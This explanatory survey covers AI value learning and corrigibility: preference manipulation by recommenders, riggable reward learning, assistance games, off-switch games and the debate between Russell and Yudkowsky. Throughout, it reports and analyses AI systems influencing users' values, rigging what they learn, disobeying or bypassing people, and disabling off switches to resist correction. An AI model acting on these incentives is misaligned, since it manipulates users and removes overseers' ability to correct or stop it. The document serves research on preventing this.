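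Shah pointed out that this is still ambitious value learning, but it assumes that people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their life to go. He thought this assumption was better than most of its kind, but possibly false. Dai said it was false in his own case. He wants autonomy and freedom from manipulation, he said, only because he does not know how to safely let an AI argue with him about his values. If he did know, he might not bother to work them out alone. Shah answered that the inferred utility function could still be close enough to give us a great future.

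Another reader, Lukas Gloor, thought it trivially true that a different past would have given him different values. He might care about different things if he had read Eliezer Yudkowsky before Peter Singer. But he did not think this mattered if the learner starts from the present person. It could matter whether that person's values could still develop in different ways. Shah thought they could, even the goals people hold after careful reflection. Someone who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments could end up with different goals from someone who hears only the other.

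Gloor accepted this, but hoped that the order in which he heard arguments would rarely make something he now considers very important become unimportant, provided nobody was pressuring him for purposes other than helping him. That condition is hard to guarantee when an AI system chooses which arguments he hears. He also thought that partly open values are not necessarily bad, which seems right for a person. But if a system has to maximise one utility function, partly open values mean that the data do not determine which function that is.

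Psychology gives some support to both sides. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences form. After people choose between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly if they were unsure to begin with. People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. So even asking Alice what she wants can affect what she wants. But broad values such as security and benevolence are relatively stable. These findings fit Gloor's hope that firm convictions would survive, but they also suggest that weaker preferences depend a good deal on what happens to people.

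*PRISM-X* (2026) also found stable preferences. Researchers showed people the answers they had given about 22 months earlier, describing how they wanted an AI model to behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that their answer still represented their preferences. However, agreeing with an old answer is easier than writing the same one again, and these opinions were about AI behaviour, not about how to live.

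### When the system changes the person

An assistant can influence Alice as well as observe her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows for this by adding the person's cognitive state to the standard model of states and actions. This state covers her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so two versions of the same person may judge the same event differently. An action by the system can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state.

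If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the system can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward functions count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide, which they call notions of alignment.

Suppose an app plans Alice's next ten evenings and can give her either a book or a social media feed each evening. She currently values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening with the feed at 2. A single evening with the feed would permanently change these values to 1 for reading and 10 for the feed. (Real changes are slower, but the argument is the same.) If the app does nothing, she reads.

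By her initial values, ten evenings of reading are worth 50 and ten with the feed are worth 20, so the app should not change her. If each option is judged instead by the values she would end up with, the feed is worth 100 and reading is still worth 50, because reading leaves her values as they are. By that standard, the app should change her.

| Notion of alignment | Which values count | What the app should offer |
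| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Books (50 against 20) |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end, applied to all ten evenings | The feed (100 against 50) |
| Real-time reward | Those she has on each evening, for that evening | The feed (2 + 9 × 10 = 92 against 50) |
| Myopic reward | Those she has tonight, for tonight only | Books (5 against 2) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had if the app did nothing | Books (50 against 20) |
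| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has on each evening, but the app must not affect how they develop | Books (50) |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could have; the app must do at least as well as doing nothing by all of them | Books |

The last name is short for "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable". Alice loses 3 by her initial values every evening she spends with the feed, so no plan that includes the feed can pass this test. Better books could pass if the app found some that were worth 6 to her now and would be worth 2 after the change, because both versions of Alice would approve.

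Most of these notions protect Alice from the feed. Now suppose the two activities are instead sitting on the sofa, worth 5 to her, and running, worth 2. After she takes up running, the sofa would be worth 1 and running 10. Most people would be glad if an assistant got her to start. But the numbers are the same as before, so the notions that kept her reading would now keep her on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which influence is legitimate.

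Each notion also has its own problems. A system that maximises a person's initial values can trap the person in them. In one example, Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns what he values. If he later loses interest, the system's objective would require it to draw him back in. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will give the same answers as long as he believes the theories.

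A system that follows a person's initial values may even have to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that follows his initial values should push him into becoming a poet and keep him one, even though his new reward function gives −10 at every step.

If the system relies on how Alice's values would have developed without it, it can't improve on that development. Forbidding all influence on her values may leave the system with almost nothing to do, and doing nothing may also be the only policy that satisfies ParetoUD. A privileged reward function works if the designers choose it well, but value learning was supposed to solve the problem of choosing it.

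Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these notions without saying so. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Language models trained on human comparisons come closer to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Developers who learn a reward model once and then train a system on it for long conversations are close to using initial reward.

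### Planning further ahead

An app that maximises real-time reward would give Alice a book if it planned for one evening. If it planned for two, it would show her the feed, because the feed would yield a total reward of 2 + 10 = 12 and the book 5 + 5 = 10. Carroll and colleagues generalise this result to cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. They prove that if the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

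Planning only one step ahead is not safe either. Clickbait earns clicks immediately but reduces users' trust in the system later, so a recommender with a short planning horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore make some kinds of influence possible or more rewarding for the system while revealing the later drawbacks of others, and no single length removes every kind.

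They reach these conclusions while assuming that the system knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how each action would change her, so better inference would not help the app choose between the two Alices. An IRL learner that began watching her after the change could correctly infer that she valued the feed at 10 and reading at 1, but nothing in her later behaviour would show that an app had caused this. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values count.

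Their model gives Alice no direct way to express a view about being changed. She might accept gradual change but object to a system that transforms her in a week. To address this, the longer version of Kanwal and Tran's paper, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step.

If we measure change by adding up the changes in Alice's two numbers, going from 5 and 2 to 1 and 10 is a change of 4 + 8 = 12. A total limit of 3 would prevent this, while a limit of 1 per evening would only spread it over twelve evenings. Either limit would restrict running as much as the feed, so someone would still have to decide which changes should have a higher limit.

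### Learning processes that a system can bias

A system that learns its reward function while acting on it can have a reason to influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when this happens. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function after any complete history of actions and observations.

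In the paper's main example, a child has to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer from either parent as settling which career is right. A banker can earn a reward of 10 and a doctor only 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother teaches the child nothing and just selects the easier reward function.

They propose two conditions that a good learning process should meet:

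- It is unriggable if the system cannot change, on average, which reward function it will end up with. For each history h, let R̄(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. Then Σ P(h | π) R̄(h), summed over all histories, must be the same for every policy π.
- It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the system's actions cannot affect. The system can then discover these facts but not alter them.

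If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on which of them the child asks.

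Meeting only the weaker condition can lead to strange behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the system can swap this reward for one that pays 1 if its opponent wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The system will still make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

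Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same optimal behaviour. The counterpart may need odd reward functions, such as one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

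A riggable process can even lead to a certain loss. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the reward of 1 it could get as a doctor. Yet asking her is worse than asking the father by both reward functions. An unriggable process never leads to such a loss, but any riggable one does after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

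Their remedy is to ask what would have happened without the system. If we tell the system to maximise the reward function that somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing so if we instead tell it to maximise the function that somebody would have written had we never switched it on.

They tested this in a small grid, where every move reduced the reward by 0.1 and the mother's answer counted as correct. The ordinary learner could ask either parent or neither. If it asked neither, it gave each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual learner used the answer the mother would have given.

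| What the parents would say | Reward the ordinary learner expected | Reward it really earned | Reward the counterfactual learner earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the learner knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", as the learner knows | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal probability | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents, because it can count half of the banker's reward as long as nobody tells it to be a doctor. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

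Alice's app would have a riggable process if its designers told it to maximise whatever she values at the end of the ten evenings, because showing her the feed leads to one reward function and giving her books leads to another. The counterfactual remedy would make the app serve the values she would have had without it. This closely resembles the natural shifts notion in the earlier table and has the same drawback, since the app would ignore anything worthwhile she learned with its help.

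Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. Many designers would probably prefer to be able to correct the system, even if it might try to influence the corrections.

### Experiments on recommenders and language models

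An earlier paper by Carroll and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), measured the problem with simulated users. A recommender trained without restrictions scored 7.49 by the preferences it had produced in its users, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. Adding a penalty for shifting preferences lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. But the researchers decided how the simulated users' preferences would change, so the result does not show how easily real people's preferences shift.

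It is hard to tell whether real users' tastes have changed at all. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The platform became more engaging and remained so after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and then rearranged their feeds. Users may have wanted this content all along, but the recommender had not detected it. Someone looking only at the clicks could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed their tastes.

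In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Talking to the AI made people more likely to choose an AI even if they had originally preferred a human.

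In a separate study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Among those who discussed personal topics, the share who would choose an AI for personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (They could choose both.) Among those who discussed impersonal topics, neither share changed much. These figures reflect what people said they would do, not whom they later turned to.

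People's values may not have changed. After five minutes with the AI, they rated its emotional support higher than they had expected to, so they may simply have discovered that it was better than they thought. An observer could then treat the change as ordinary learning. But a month of such conversations might also make people less willing to confide in each other, a change they would have rejected at the start, and the same percentages fit both explanations.

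A system can apparently influence its users without knowing them well. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models used earlier conversations or a survey to personalise their answers. Several changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation.

The clearest evidence that how much people want something can differ from how much they like it comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model to increase or decrease how much it sought a relationship with its user. Then 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more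 engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

Over the same period, people grew more attached and became sadder when conversations ended. This sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the month, users of those versions also scored almost 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The relationship-seeking versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

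Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. If such people act on what they want, a learner that uses only their choices will infer that they increasingly value the AI's company, while one that relies on their daily ratings will infer that they value it less over time.

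## Acting before the inference is finished

An assistant must act while it is still learning what Alice wants, and its estimate may stay wrong however long it watches her. If it treats the estimate as final, it will act on every error in it. One approach is for the assistant to track its own uncertainty and leave decisions to people who are likely to know better. More modest approaches limit how hard it pursues its estimate, confine it to a single task, or train it on written principles.

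### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple plan of running IRL and maximising the inferred reward function. First, a robot that adopted people's reward functions as its own would see them drink coffee in the morning and learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting people what they want. Second, IRL treats the person as if she were acting alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, and a robot that only watches cannot ask what a button does.

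Their alternative is a game for two players, which they called cooperative IRL and researchers now usually call an assistance game. At every step, the person and the robot receive the same reward

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. She knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities when it sees what she does. The rules contain no reward for teaching or for asking questions, but both can pay, because a better-informed robot earns more for both players.

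In one of their examples, Alice values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 together. A robot that runs ordinary IRL can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. She should do this whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

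A person who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to do this. They also prove that the best pair of policies for the person and the robot depends only on the current state and the probabilities the robot currently assigns to what she might value. This makes the pair much easier to compute, though still hard. But the person and the robot can count on following that pair only if they have agreed on it beforehand, and real users have made no such agreement.

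### The off switch

In an assistance game, a robot can have a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and has three choices. It can act without waiting for the person's decision. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a payoff of 0.

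Suppose an assistant is about to book a non-refundable holiday for Alice. The holiday is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If Alice never makes a mistake, she will allow a good holiday and stop a bad one, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in ten, she stops a tenth of the good holidays and allows a tenth of the bad ones, and asking her is worth

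0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

More generally, if the holiday is good with probability p, booking is worth 20p − 10 and asking this fallible Alice is worth 10p − 1. The two are equal at p = 0.9.

| Chance that the holiday is good | Book at once | Ask Alice, if she never errs | Ask Alice, if she errs one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
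| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about what she wants. If lightning hit the off switch half the time, regardless of how good the holiday was, waiting would be worth only 1 (half of 2).

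For a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting over its next-best choice:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance that the person allows the action rises with its value, and P(correction) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A less certain robot has a larger σ² and more reason to wait. If her decisions have nothing to do with the action's value, π′ is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

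Later work extends the analysis beyond the bell curve and a single kind of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, consider several limits on human rationality and confirm that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

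A designer could make the robot wait more often by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but the robot would then be worse at choosing what to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the extra uncertainty lowered the value the person got from the robot, especially when the robot had many possible actions.

### When neither side knows everything

So far Alice has been able to judge the holiday at least as well as the assistant, apart from her occasional mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an assistant can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational person if each knows something the other does not.

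Suppose Alice wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the two versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The wrong code may crash the computer or just fail to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
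| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, Alice should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff across the two versions is then 1. They can raise it to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This is the best they can do, even though the assistant bypasses Alice half the time and she never makes a mistake.

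If the assistant could tell Alice everything it knows, it could leave every decision to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues construct cases in which partly closing the gap between what the two know means the assistant should defer less often. This can happen when the person learns more, when the assistant learns less, or when they can exchange a limited amount of information. This matters for very capable systems because people are unlikely to see everything such a system sees.

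### Confidence in a wrong model

An assistant that is 95% sure about a holiday would not change its mind even if Alice said no. It expects her to refuse 10% of good holidays and 90% of bad ones. After a refusal, the chance that the holiday is good is therefore

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68,

so booking it still looks better than not booking it. If the 95% is accurate, this protects Alice from her own mistakes. But suppose that only half of the holidays the assistant is 95% sure about are really good. Booking them is then worth 0 on average, and asking her would have been worth 4.

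*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines where such misplaced confidence can come from. In its simulations, a person gives an order in every round, and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot uses her past orders to infer how much weight she gives to each feature of the available actions. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences correctly can serve her better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. The simulated robot obeys less often as it learns more, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

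This went wrong when the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that just followed orders. For example, if Alice cares who else is going on a holiday but the assistant's model includes only price and weather, it will mistake some of her sensible refusals for errors. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient, and it still eventually learned to serve the person as well as possible.

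Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. After a single order, a robot that picks the best-fitting reward function should nearly always agree with the order, because almost any order is best under some reward function. The robot can therefore start with a trial period in which it always obeys, and check whether its model can explain each order on its own. If the model often can't, the robot should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. The test detects only errors that leave orders unexplained, so a model that can attribute any order to some combination of wants will pass even if it picks the wrong combination.

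Designers can also make errors in the reward functions they let the system consider. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives scenarios in which such errors remove the system's incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argues that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right, such as a small, verified module. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise treats deference as conditional on calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person, and as weaker if either condition fails.

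### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks uncertainty about human values will not make a very capable system accept correction, because the system can resolve the uncertainty and then act. The LessWrong page *updated deference* gives the full objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a simpler version, in which a system starts making blue paperclips for people and they rush to switch it off.

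The system concludes that people do not want blue paperclips. Suppose it now thinks they want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If the best it could achieve by knowing the answer is worth 1, picking one of the two is worth 0.5 on average, and so is making half of each. If people would achieve 0.6 without the system, it should let them switch it off. With a million possibilities instead of two, guessing would be almost worthless and the case for shutting down would look even stronger.

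But the system can also stay on, find out whether people want paperclips or staples, and then make whichever they want, for a value close to 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their off-switch game leaves out this option, because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

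This would be fine if people wanted one of the two. If they want neither, the system will still settle on one of them and resist anyone who tries to stop it. If it can predict this, it has a reason to resist from the beginning. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its learning rule.

*updated deference* considers some repairs. Designers could make the system believe that human behaviour reveals nothing more about the right utility function. But the system defers only because it thinks people act in accordance with that function, which means it can learn more about the function by watching them. Designers could also leave it with uncertainty that no observation can resolve. It would then maximise the average over the remaining possibilities, just as if it had been certain. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah argues more generally that an uncertain system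 also maximises a single function once it has taken in all the evidence. He thinks uncertainty is useful for other reasons, but does not expect it to make that function safe.

A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* also asked whether a system could treat what it learns as "interim" values, which people hold while they work out what they really want. Shah thought it might be enough for the system to be uncertain and to expect systematic human error, but that the problem was hard and nobody had yet tackled it.

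### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and helped to develop assistance games, rejects the objection. In an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the paperclip story is circular, because the system can become certain of something terrible only if its designers gave every better possibility a probability of zero. A properly designed system, he says, would start with weak beliefs that exclude very little, then act cautiously and ask permission while it learned.

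Russell also denies that the system could simply stay on and keep watching. Watching is itself an action and may use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless watching is certain to be harmless, the system has the same reason to ask permission for it as for anything else. Even if the learned function were slightly wrong, people might still get 99.9% of the value they could have had, which is probably much more than they would achieve alone. He thinks that having a machine search for human values is progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them.

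Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop asking once the expected benefit of more evidence no longer justifies gathering it, even if it is still uncertain. He believes that any learning rule people can currently write down would by then have settled on something very far from human values. If somebody did find a rule that led to the right values, the system would be safe to leave in charge, but people would still be unable to correct it.

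Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the system's model of human values could be wrong in a way that evidence cannot correct. The mathematics of IRL supports Yudkowsky here. Even if the system's starting belief includes the truth, evidence from behaviour cannot rule out a false alternative that predicts the same behaviour, such as the exact opposite reward function. Russell's 99.9% also measures the outcome for people rather than the error in the reward function. In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, a reward function that was 87% correct led to the worst possible policy.

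But none of this proves that a realistic system would end up far from human values. A system that has learned from human writing starts with much better assumptions than one that considers every mathematical possibility. It can also talk to people, and if it responds to their objections as Russell intends, they may be able to correct many errors before it becomes confident. This argument is most serious for systems that learn much faster than people can check them.

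*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function Alice has, but not about whether she has one. If her wants are partly unsettled, the system will still look for the function that fits her best.

It may be possible to make a system accept correction without relying on its uncertainty. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, does this by modifying the goal. The system predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block any change to its goal without giving up any reward, and chooses the action with the highest prediction, one step at a time. It gains nothing from actually blocking a change, because the prediction already assumes that it could. The method produced the intended behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models given the goal in a prompt. It lets people replace a bad goal, but they still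 have to notice that the goal is bad.

### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person has a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that cannot see the blueprint helps to build the house. Both gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect change.

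A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. AssistanceZero, the algorithm that succeeded, separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose an action. The researchers trained the assistant with a simulated person, which they based on 18 recorded building sessions by five people. They then compared it with assistants that had learned by imitation:

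| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's moves | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

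The result shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, and with houses and people that the assistant did not encounter in training. It does not test Yudkowsky's objection, because the person always knew exactly what she wanted and the assistant's model could always represent it. Designers can also easily lose the benefits of the shared reward. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and they warned that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

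Even in a very small game, a robot that relies on ordinary IRL can be impossible to correct in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Alice wants the wide shape, but the robot is 75% sure that she wants the tall one.

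If Alice puts her block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building the wide shape would always do this, and someone building the tall shape would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises from 25% to only 40%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If Alice starts on top, she rules out the wide shape. They therefore build the tall shape whichever move she makes, and the same is true whenever the robot begins more than two thirds sure of that shape, however rational it believes her to be.

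A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal can avoid this. It assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have started on top, since that would have left no doubt, so it takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works from any starting belief if the person is rational enough. But a user who wanted the tall shape and started at the side without thinking about signals would get the wide one. They accept that users may not behave as the robot assumes, but argue that it will still respond more readily to what people do than an ordinary IRL robot would.

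Larger games have a computational limit that better modelling cannot remove. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who learn to cooperate over many rounds. Their algorithms are efficient and eventually achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

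This guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm as well. What she wants can change from round to round, but it must not depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so the result does not cover an assistant that influences what she wants.

### Limited optimisation

A system can optimise less hard for its estimate of human values, instead of improving the estimate or deferring to people. For example, it might accept any plan that scores above some threshold. Shah's main example in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* is the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in some distribution by expected utility and chooses at random from the top few per cent.

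Suppose the distribution consists of plans that people ordinarily make. One plan in a million would be a disaster, but the learned utility function mistakenly gives it the highest score. A maximiser will choose that plan whenever it is available. A quantilizer that draws from the best 1% will choose it on average only once in 10,000 decisions, because drawing from the best 1% makes any plan at most 100 times more likely than it was in the original distribution. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of choosing it at least once is still about 63%.

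A quantilizer can work with an imperfect utility function, as long as the function ranks ordinary plans roughly correctly. If the function reverses Alice's preferences, the plans it ranks in the top 1% will be the worst 1% for her. The quantilizer also needs a source of plans that are mostly safe. For a familiar task, designers can take these from records of what people do. They have no such records for a situation that nobody has faced before, and a plan that was harmless elsewhere may be harmful there.

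### Narrow value learning

Narrow value learning reduces what the system has to infer. The Minecraft assistant had to work out which house a person was building, but not how much she valued houses compared with friendship. Mistakes in a limited task also tend to show quickly, and the person gives new instructions for the next task, so an error in the estimate doesn't have to last.

The system still has to infer what the task leaves unsaid. An assistant that arranges an appointment should not lie to get it, even if nobody told it not to. The system must also recognise when it faces a kind of situation it hasn't learned about. The Minecraft assistant coped well with new houses, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a different task.

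Shah argues that if safe methods cannot exceed human performance, companies will have an economic incentive to use unsafe methods that can. Narrow methods can outperform people at some tasks, as Google Maps does at finding routes, but companies have an incentive to keep widening the task. Even a "narrow" goal such as running a company for a year involves employees' health, customers' privacy and the law, so an agent pursuing it would need to understand a large part of what people care about.

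### Written principles

Developers of language models increasingly write down the behaviour they want and train the model on the description. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A typical principle is that the model should be honest.

With principles like these, the model does not have to infer from behaviour alone that honesty matters. But it still has to infer what a user means, what counts as harm in an unfamiliar case, and which value should take priority when two conflict. It also has to interpret the words in those principles as people do.

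Unlike the incentive in the off-switch game, an instruction to accept human oversight applies however confident the model is, so it need not weaken as the model learns. This is an advantage only if the model follows the instruction in situations its training did not include.

*The Veto Variable* describes a reason for hope from Christiano. Training that rewards a model for deferring and penalises it for avoiding shutdown could plausibly produce a stable tendency to accept correction.

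But training examples can fit more than one reading of an instruction, just as Alice's heated room fitted two versions of her reward. If people were right in every correction the model saw during training, it may have learned to accept all corrections, or only those it agrees with. The difference will show only when the model is confident that a person is wrong, which is also when a robot in the off-switch game may stop deferring.
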